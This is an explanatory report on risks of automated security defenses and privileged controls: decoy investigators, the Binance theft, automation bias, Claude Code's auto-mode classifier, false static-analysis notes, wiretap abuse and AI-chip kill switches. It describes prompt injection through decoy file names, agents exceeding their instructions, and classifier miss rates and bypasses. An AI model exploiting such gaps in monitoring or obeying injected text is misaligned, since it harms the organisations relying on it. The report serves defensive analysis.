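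A company might use a language model to sort the 1,010 alerts. This could remove most of the false ones, but it also gives the attacker a second chance to avoid detection. If forged notes fooled the model as often as they fooled GPT-4o mini without defenses, only about 3 of the 9.9 detected attacks would still be flagged after sorting. At the 15% rate, about 8 would. People who sort the alerts themselves make different kinds of mistakes, especially when nearly all the alerts are harmless.

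A decoy is a fake resource, such as a storage folder with a tempting name, that no employee has any reason to open. Any contact with it is therefore suspicious, which reduces false alarms. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, connected a decoy folder on Amazon's cloud to an AI agent that investigates whoever accesses it. In ten staged intrusions, the agent fully reconstructed nine and produced each report in four or five minutes.

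Manivannan and Alharthi point out, though, that a decoy gives attackers a better way to reach the agent. Amazon's logs record file names exactly as the user typed them. If a decoy accepts new files, an intruder who suspects a trap can write instructions into file names, expecting an automated investigator to read them. The agent might then repeat the intruder's version of events in a report that staff trust because the agent's other reports were accurate.

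The researchers propose separating the facts that Amazon itself records, such as the account and network address, from anything the visitor supplied, and shortening and clearly marking the visitor's text before the model reads it. Their prototype did not include these safeguards, which they consider necessary before anyone uses such a system for real. Their ten scenarios did not include an injection, so the study identifies the weakness without measuring it. Marking text as data also gave only partial protection in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. A safer decoy might refuse new files altogether, but it would look less convincing and record less of what an intruder wants to do.

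### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 shows the opposite danger, responding too slowly to a real alarm. The company's incident report, published five days later, mentions an internal AI tool among the things the attackers used. Binance (2026) promised to cover all customer losses.

The attack began in June, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). An engineer on the team that handles Binance's wallets, which hold the keys to its cryptocurrency, used a search engine to find a developer tool and downloaded a malicious copy. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were.

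In September the attackers contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and invited him to interviews at a company that did not exist. He downloaded a coding test containing malware. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's endpoint protection software missed the malware and that the attackers removed traces of the break-in. On October 20 they used the engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send transactions through the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets.

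The FBI blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement.

#### What the AI tool did

Reports do not establish what the AI tool was for. It may have been a coding assistant or a general office agent, in which case the theft is an example of a hijacked business tool and is weak evidence about defensive automation. The reports also don't explain how the attackers used the tool, so there is no basis for calling the theft a case of prompt injection or forged logs.

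Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks only the tool was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reuse of credentials and an overly broad permission, and says, "None of it required a model." He advises running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine. That would probably have stopped the September break-in even if nobody had recognized the recruiter as a fraud.

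The tool is still relevant to access control because any AI tool that can reach several engineers' computers, whatever its purpose, gives an intruder on one of them a possible route to the rest. A defensive agent would often need even wider access, because it has to investigate and repair machines across the company. The Binance case makes that danger more believable but doesn't show how large it is.

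#### An alarm without a plan

The first transfers took almost $400 million, which was enough to alert Binance. After it began investigating, another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left the exchange, followed by about 50 more transactions. Binance eventually suspended withdrawals and worked with other platforms to freeze or intercept about $2.85 billion. The company said it lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access and authorizations.

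Aqua Security had a related problem after the first Trivy theft, when it replaced its credentials but left the attacker with some that still worked. Both companies knew something was wrong before the worst of the damage. At that point, a complete list of credentials, a tested way to cancel them, and someone with the authority to do it immediately would have been more useful than a better detector.

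Some of that response could be automatic, and here the savings justify the false alarms. Suppose a fixed limit on outgoing transfers had paused all withdrawals after the first $400 million and saved the other $5.9 billion. If a mistaken pause costs the company $1 million, the limit is worthwhile even with 5,900 mistaken pauses for each real theft, or about 3,000 if the $2.85 billion would have been frozen anyway. The $1 million figure is invented, but the true cost would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

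Such a limit needs no language model and doesn't process text from outsiders, so forged logs can't influence it. It would have to run somewhere an attacker couldn't change it with the stolen credentials. An attacker could still trigger it to block customers' withdrawals, but that would be much less harmful than the theft.

#### More AI monitoring

Binance had promoted its AI defenses earlier in the year. According to company figures summarized in OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), more than 100 AI models blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds and prevented 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between early 2025 and early 2026. These totals are hard to interpret as losses avoided, because some of the blocked payments may have been legitimate and some of the attempts would have failed anyway.

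The theft is consistent with the figures, since those systems mainly protect customers from fraud and the thieves went through Binance's own engineers. There is some evidence that Binance's defenses have also worked against attacks on staff. The company says it stopped 57 attempts linked to North Korea in 2026. According to DL News' *Binance and Kraken dodged Coinbase-style breaches using AI, employee access rules*, criminals had earlier tried to bribe employees at several exchanges, and AI and strict access rules protected Binance and Kraken while Coinbase lost customer data. It is unclear how much the AI and the access rules each contributed.

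After the theft, Binance expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behavior and tightened controls on devices and on the service that approves transfers. Monitoring transfers alone would have limits. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an expert discussing an earlier theft from another exchange says that once attackers gain privileged access by deception, their transactions "may appear normal within expected behavior patterns." Monitoring developers' computers looks more promising, because the attackers controlled two wallet developers' systems for nine days before they took any money. Ordinary endpoint protection had failed to detect the malware they used to get in.

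The new monitoring would face the same weaknesses as the agents in the experiments. Attackers on a developer's computer can delete or forge much of its telemetry, so the monitor needs records from systems the attackers don't control. Wallet developers also do unusual things for legitimate reasons, and takeovers are rare, so most of the monitor's alerts will be false. If the monitor can only raise an alarm, its mistakes take up staff time, but if Binance also lets it lock accounts or change the wallet service, an intruder who hijacks it gains those powers.

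## Human approval of automated decisions

Many organizations try to limit the risks of automated defenses by having a person approve each important action. This helps only if the person notices when the machine is wrong and is willing to overrule it. Armies, airlines and hospitals used this arrangement long before AI agents existed, and it has often worked less well than they expected.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

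During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. Patriot uses radar to track objects in the air, software to classify them, and missiles to destroy the ones that look like threats. In March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On April 2, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) lists 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war, made up of nine successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and these two mistakes.

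The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the way Patriot operated was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army trained crews to trust its software. This would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq crews engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one error in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test. But there were so few enemy missiles that the two mistakes made up 18% of all engagements. Most alerts from a security monitor are false for the same reason.

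The human crew could have stopped the system from firing at the Tornado. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had concentrated on generic threats and paid too little attention to identifying false alarms.

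Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Army's review of the crews' performance, traced the mistakes to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not include the warnings about it. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also made people more confident in it. As engineers automated more of the system over 25 years, the crew's job changed from operating it to supervising it, but training still emphasized routine drills. An Army board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training.

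Automation was only part of the cause. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and batteries were poorly connected to the rest of the air defense network. The Defense Science Board often had too little data to determine exactly what went wrong. Hawley (2017) described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The same automation also served its main purpose, since no Iraqi ballistic missile that Patriot engaged caused any damage.

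After the shootdowns, US commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agreed and also called for crews with more expertise, because a person who accepts every recommendation provides no real control.

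### Why supervising a machine is difficult

The psychologist Bainbridge had explained much of this twenty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they understand well enough. The operator does the rest, which usually means watching the machine for mistakes and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

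Monitoring an automated process and taking over in an emergency both need skills that automation weakens. Skills deteriorate without practice, and an operator who used to run the process all day now runs it only in emergencies, which tend to be the hardest part of the job. Monitoring is also difficult because people cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

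According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), the paradox is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator becomes. Operators get plenty of practice with a system that fails every day but almost none with one that fails every five years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on training.

Security teams may face the same problem with AI agents that sort alerts. Junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by working through routine alerts. If an agent handles those, the analysts will see mostly difficult cases, without the experience that would help them. Senior analysts can rely for some years on skills they already have, so the loss of skill may not become obvious until they leave.

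### Experiments on complacency and bias

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

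After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures. When participants only had to monitor the routine, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. Both findings are discouraging for security work, where software often behaves the same way for weeks and analysts usually have several things to do at once.

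Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, when people miss what the machine failed to flag, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong instructions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on both, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999.

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, with a total of 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond. It was correct for 88 events, silent for six and wrong for six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

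| Events | Average correct responses with the aid | Average correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was correct | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka reports errors for silent and wrong prompts, which the table converts to correct responses. The "about 6" is the total minus the other figures.

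The aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about 6, so it was worth having if every error did the same harm. It would have done more harm than good if each error it caused did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each error it prevented. That could easily be true in security, because attackers look for whatever the defense misses.

Almost a quarter of the students who had the aid followed all six wrong instructions. Yet on average they guessed that it caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%. They relied on the aid without overrating it, which suggests that telling people a machine's error rate may not be enough to make them check it.

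Professionals also make these errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
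|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated, so these rates can't be applied directly to hospitals. The study's design still raises a security concern, because an attacker who had taken over an AI assistant could also have it give correct suggestions for a while before switching to wrong ones.

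Other studies have found smaller effects. In a 2012 review of research on automation bias, much of it from medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt combined several experiments and found that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%. If doctors without an aid were wrong 20% of the time, bad advice would raise that to about 25%. This effect is moderate and much smaller than the one in the mammogram study.

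The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labeling task. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work, or if they already had a favorable view of AI. Approval screens for AI agents have the same problem with effort, since approving a command takes one click and investigating it may take several minutes.

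Programmers have described this in their own work. In an interview for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one engineer said, "I become lazy with AI tools," and described overlooking things instead of reading code line by line. The engineer still thought the productivity gain was worth the loss in security. A few interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are consistent with the experiments.

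### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users have approval fatigue, meaning they see so many requests that they stop reading them.

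A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that reviewers are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence because they show people disabling an inconvenient safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have set up standing approval for some commands.

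The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests.

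These testers were working on someone else's code in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, which probably made them more careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. These conditions less easily explain the decline during the session.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that receives the user's messages and the commands the agent is trying to run. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviews whatever was flagged.

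The two checks together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions when run on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic employees. The share of dangerous actions they missed varied widely from test to test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Classifier, 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| Classifier, Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Classifier, commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
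| Classifier, 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Paid testers, same commands as the classifier | 86% |

The 17% miss rate is the most realistic figure, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

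The classifier does much worse on harder cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these actions never reached it, because Claude Code can edit files inside the user's project without a classifier check. The Friendly Fire attack also got past the classifier.

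In the study with paid testers, adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved commands by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

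None of this shows that the classifier is better than an attentive expert. Anthropic acknowledged when it introduced auto mode that a user who had been carefully checking every action might be less safe with it, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier compares more favorably with users who approve actions inattentively, and they are probably more common.

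### When an AI trusts another tool

Misplaced trust remains a problem when an AI replaces the human reviewer. Programmers often give a language model the results of static analysis, in which a conventional program examines code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models notice when those results are wrong.

Liu and Gao used pairs of functions, which are short sections of code, from real C and C++ projects. One function in each pair had a security flaw and the other was the corrected version. A model classified each function as safe or vulnerable, sometimes with notes from an analysis tool. Liu and Gao made some of these notes false. A false assurance was a note that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm was a note that an existing check was missing. The model could disprove either one by reading the code.

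The model deepseek-chat recognized 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. Surprisingly, false alarms increased the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared, from 67% with true notes to 79%. The alarms apparently made the model look for the check, which it found, while the assurances gave it no reason to look.

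To compare models that differ in how readily they call code vulnerable, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts from false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts from false alarms)

For deepseek-chat, false assurances increased "safe" verdicts by 11 percentage points, and false alarms reduced "vulnerable" verdicts by 12. The asymmetry is 11 − (−12) = 23 points. A positive result means the model accepts assurances more readily than alarms. Liu and Gao then wrote down their prediction and tested seven new models, which had an average asymmetry of 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). In four of the seven, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by 13 to 19 points.

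Two of the first four models detected vulnerabilities as often, or almost as often, when the notes contained false assurances, but they also labeled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes. The study tested 11 model setups from four Chinese companies, most without step-by-step reasoning, and gave each model one function at a time. It doesn't show how often false assurances would mislead a leading agent with access to a whole project.

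The result still matters when one tool checks another, because an attacker who took over a scanner like Trivy could make it report malicious code as clean, and an AI reviewer might accept that report more readily than a false warning. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which could have been chance, so the models gained little from the tool to offset the risk. Liu and Gao also cite an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers.

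Telling the model to be skeptical did not reliably help. The best instruction, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, improved accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on one set of functions, but not when Liu and Gao repeated the test on another set. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step worked better. When deepseek-chat then saw which notes had failed the check, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points on new code, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant.

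### Remedies with evidence behind them

Adding a second person did not help in a laboratory experiment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone on similar simulated flights. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. This resembles the shirking that Sagan described among guards, although the second person in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve and so was not free to watch the instruments.

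In the same study, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is likely because trained people remember to check when they see a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the automation misses an event. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

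Having reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation can also help. Liu and Gao cite research in which people who had to do this relied less on the AI. Explanations from the AI can increase reliance, but they reduce it if they make the answer easy to check. When a security agent requests approval to disconnect a server, it should therefore show the relevant log entries instead of a persuasive summary. Preferably, the entries should come from a source that outsiders can't write to.

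Work by Parasuraman and colleagues supports giving the reviewer fewer things to do, since participants monitored well when monitoring was their only task. This is expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual commands. Part of that difference must come from taste, since people reject plans they don't like. Approving a plan also can't protect against a command that the agent chooses later, after reading hostile text.

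An organization can combine these ideas by having a classifier screen every action and send only the blocked ones to a person. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. At the rates Anthropic published in March, the classifier would block about 40 harmless commands and 8 dangerous ones. A person would review about 48 commands instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous. The person would never see the two dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so the organization would still need to limit what the agent can do. Claude Code uses a looser version, in which the agent first looks for another approach after a block and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

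Companies could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests among real requests, as Anthropic did in its study. This would measure how many dangerous requests their staff catch, which is part of *r* in the break-even calculation. It might also keep staff alert, since the flight simulator participants did better when the automation's reliability varied. That effect needs testing, though, because staff might instead learn to recognize the imitations.

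The right amount of human control over urgent decisions may depend on the situation, and Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) suggests dividing tasks between people and machines accordingly instead of permanently. A Patriot crew might need automatic firing during a mass missile attack and manual approval when many friendly aircraft are in the area. A security team could likewise let software disconnect laptops automatically during a fast-spreading attack but require approval the rest of the time. An attacker might then try to fake the emergency, so the signal that switches modes needs as much protection as the response system.

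Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The awareness requirement resembles the training that reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than having two people watch the same screen, as the student pairs did.

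Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many machine errors the human overseer must catch, so a company could formally comply with much of it by using a reviewer who approves almost everything. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves out many of the defenses that need oversight. The Act treats AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

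## Built-in interception and shutdown controls, from telephone networks to AI chips

US wiretap law also requires human approval. A telephone company may start a tap only with a court order or other lawful authorization, and one of its employees must take part. The approval matters because the law requires phone companies to build networks that can be tapped. Some US lawmakers now want AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, to have a built-in control that lets officials find out when smugglers have diverted them. Other proposals would limit what the chips can do or let someone switch them off remotely. All these controls give someone other than the owner privileged access to a machine, and outsiders may be able to take over that access.

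### How lawful interception works

Lawful interception means tapping communications with legal authority. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to be able to intercept a customer's communications, identify whom the customer contacts, and deliver both to the government. Carriers must do this unobtrusively and protect everyone else's privacy, according to *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

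Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, explain how a tap works on an Ericsson telephone switch, a computer that connects one phone line to another. Police take a warrant to the phone company, where an employee enters the suspect's number in a management program. That program instructs a tapping program inside the switch. When the suspect makes a call, the tapping program copies the conversation and sends the copy to a police line.

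The management program lists the taps staff have requested, and the tapping program lists the taps that are running. A tap running without a request is probably unauthorized, so comparing the lists can expose misuse.

Police can now request phone data through log-in portals hosted by carriers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued under Biden* (2025). Some requests cover only the numbers a suspect contacts. A spy with access to an interception system can copy calls and find information about whom the police are watching.

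Interception also limits how well a carrier can protect everyone else's calls. Vodafone Greece's network encrypted the radio link to each phone but not the calls passing through its core. Encrypting calls all the way from one phone to the other would have made lawful taps very difficult.

### The Vodafone Greece wiretaps

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three of Vodafone Greece's switches. They installed it on a fourth in October. The software tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. It sent copies of the calls to mobile phones the intruders had registered for the purpose.

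Ericsson had included a tapping program in an upgrade that Vodafone installed in early 2003, so the intruders did not have to write one. Vodafone had not bought the program for managing taps, so it had no list of authorized requests to compare with the taps running on its switches. Ericsson charged millions of dollars for the additional hardware, software and passwords needed to use the tapping feature lawfully, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006).

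The intruders hid their work well. They altered 29 of the switch software's roughly 1,760 blocks of code, kept the list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of memory, and apparently changed the commands that would have shown their programs running. Their software was discovered by accident after an update to it in January 2005 stopped some text messages from arriving, which triggered an automatic failure report. Ericsson then searched stored copies of the switches' memory and found the tapped numbers.

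Vodafone removed the software on March 8, 2005, before investigators could trace the intruders' phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis think that shutting it down almost certainly warned the intruders, although in their timeline those phones made their last calls by March 4, the day Ericsson told Vodafone about the software. Much of the other evidence was also lost. The switches kept activity logs for only five days, and a later upgrade erased access records. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007 that the culprits were still unknown.

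Spinellis recounts in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the security expert Matt Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in interception features attract abuse. Steven Bellovin, another security expert, agreed but put more emphasis on logging and procedures, which Spinellis also found severely lacking.

The break-even calculation supports Blaze. Vodafone had no lawful use for the feature at the time, so the feature brought the company no benefit and any added risk was too much. How much risk it added is harder to judge, because people able to rewrite 29 blocks of obscure code might also have been able to write a tapping program. Bellovin's point is stronger for networks that do use interception, since they can't delete the feature.

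### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, broke into US phone and internet companies. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The FBI (2025) repeated these findings the following April.

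These statements show that the hackers copied surveillance information, but not that they started their own taps, as the intruders in Greece did. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026), however, reports that Salt Typhoon reached the interception systems and was able to target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign.

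Even a list of surveillance targets' phone numbers can be valuable, because a foreign intelligence service may learn from it which of its agents the FBI has noticed. The police and the FBI also have to protect their own copies of such lists. In February 2026, the FBI began investigating an intrusion into a system where it keeps records of whom surveillance targets contact. The intrusion came through a third party and exposed targets' phone numbers. News reports linked it to China, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm that.

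According to the FCC, the Salt Typhoon hackers used publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. They do not seem to have entered the carriers' networks through the interception systems. In the break-even calculation, the systems therefore mainly increased the damage from a compromise, though they may also have made the carriers more attractive targets.

The Salt Typhoon campaign reached at least nine US carriers, including Verizon and AT&T (Gallagher, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2026). Officials estimated that it affected at least 600 organizations in more than 80 countries (Axios, *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules*, 2025).

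The US government had some warning. In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA described "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the intrusions, but that is uncertain. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old system phone networks use to communicate with one another. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to get into US networks.

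In January 2025, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their whole networks against unlawful interception. It rescinded the ruling in November, after a change of administration, arguing that the relevant part of the law covers only interception inside a carrier's switching premises and that cooperation with carriers works better. By then, carriers had agreed to fix outdated equipment faster and review who had access to it. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would also rely on voluntary standards (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The security of the networks around these compulsory interception systems therefore depends heavily on voluntary commitments.

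### Location checks for AI chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to limit its ability to build powerful AI. Smuggling weakens these controls. One estimate, cited by Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, is that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The US export control agency has no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its initial export, an expert says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

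The most promising kind of location check measures signal delay, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from an AI policy research group. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the server has an upper limit:

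*d* ≤ *ct* / 2

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out every city in China. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the real distance is probably below 1,000 kilometers.

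The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the method is harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. It can show that a chip is near an approved site, but not that it is in China. A slow reply may come from a smuggled chip or a congested network, and a chip that doesn't reply may be in Shenzhen or switched off, so officials still have to investigate. If a smuggler extracts a chip's secret key, another computer near the server can answer in its place.

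A location check also doesn't stop people from using the chip remotely. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving a US company or training AI for an intermediary with ties to China.

Checking a chip's location requires fairly little privilege. Whoever runs the check learns roughly where the chip is but doesn't need to read the owner's data or change what the chip does.

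### Usage limits and off switches

A usage limit restricts what a chip can compute. For example, it might slow a chip down when someone connects it to thousands of others, as developers do when training the most capable models. This addresses the risk that someone trains a dangerous model without permission, even on legally purchased chips. The control needs much greater privileges because it has to inspect the owner's work or interfere with it. Attackers who took it over might be able to steal trade secrets or slow down a competitor.

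Shutdown controls come in two forms that fail very differently. A chip with an expiring license stops unless it regularly receives signed permission to continue, while a chip with a remote off switch runs until it receives a signed command to stop. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, originally planned a bill that would direct regulators to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

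| Control | Problem it addresses | Privilege it creates | What a thief could do with the signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Smuggling | Learning roughly where a chip is | Fake the location of the chip that holds the key |
| Usage limit | Training dangerous models without permission | Inspecting or slowing the owner's work | Lift the limit, or slow other people's work |
| Expiring license | Smuggling and theft | Stopping a chip by refusing to renew its license | Keep unlicensed chips running |
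| Remote off switch | A dangerous AI system that is already running | Stopping a chip immediately | Stop every chip that accepts the key |

A location check uses a signing key inside the chip, while the other controls use one that authorizes permissions or commands.

### Nvidia's objection and the case for location checks

In August 2025, the AI chip company Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that off switches and hidden access in chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It argues that good security uses several layers of protection, whereas a built-in off switch is a single weakness that could disable a whole system. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

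Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington could disable. The post came after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The warning about a single point of failure is still sound. The objection to secret backdoors is less relevant to a control whose existence and design are public, and neither is a strong argument against a location check that cannot disable a chip.

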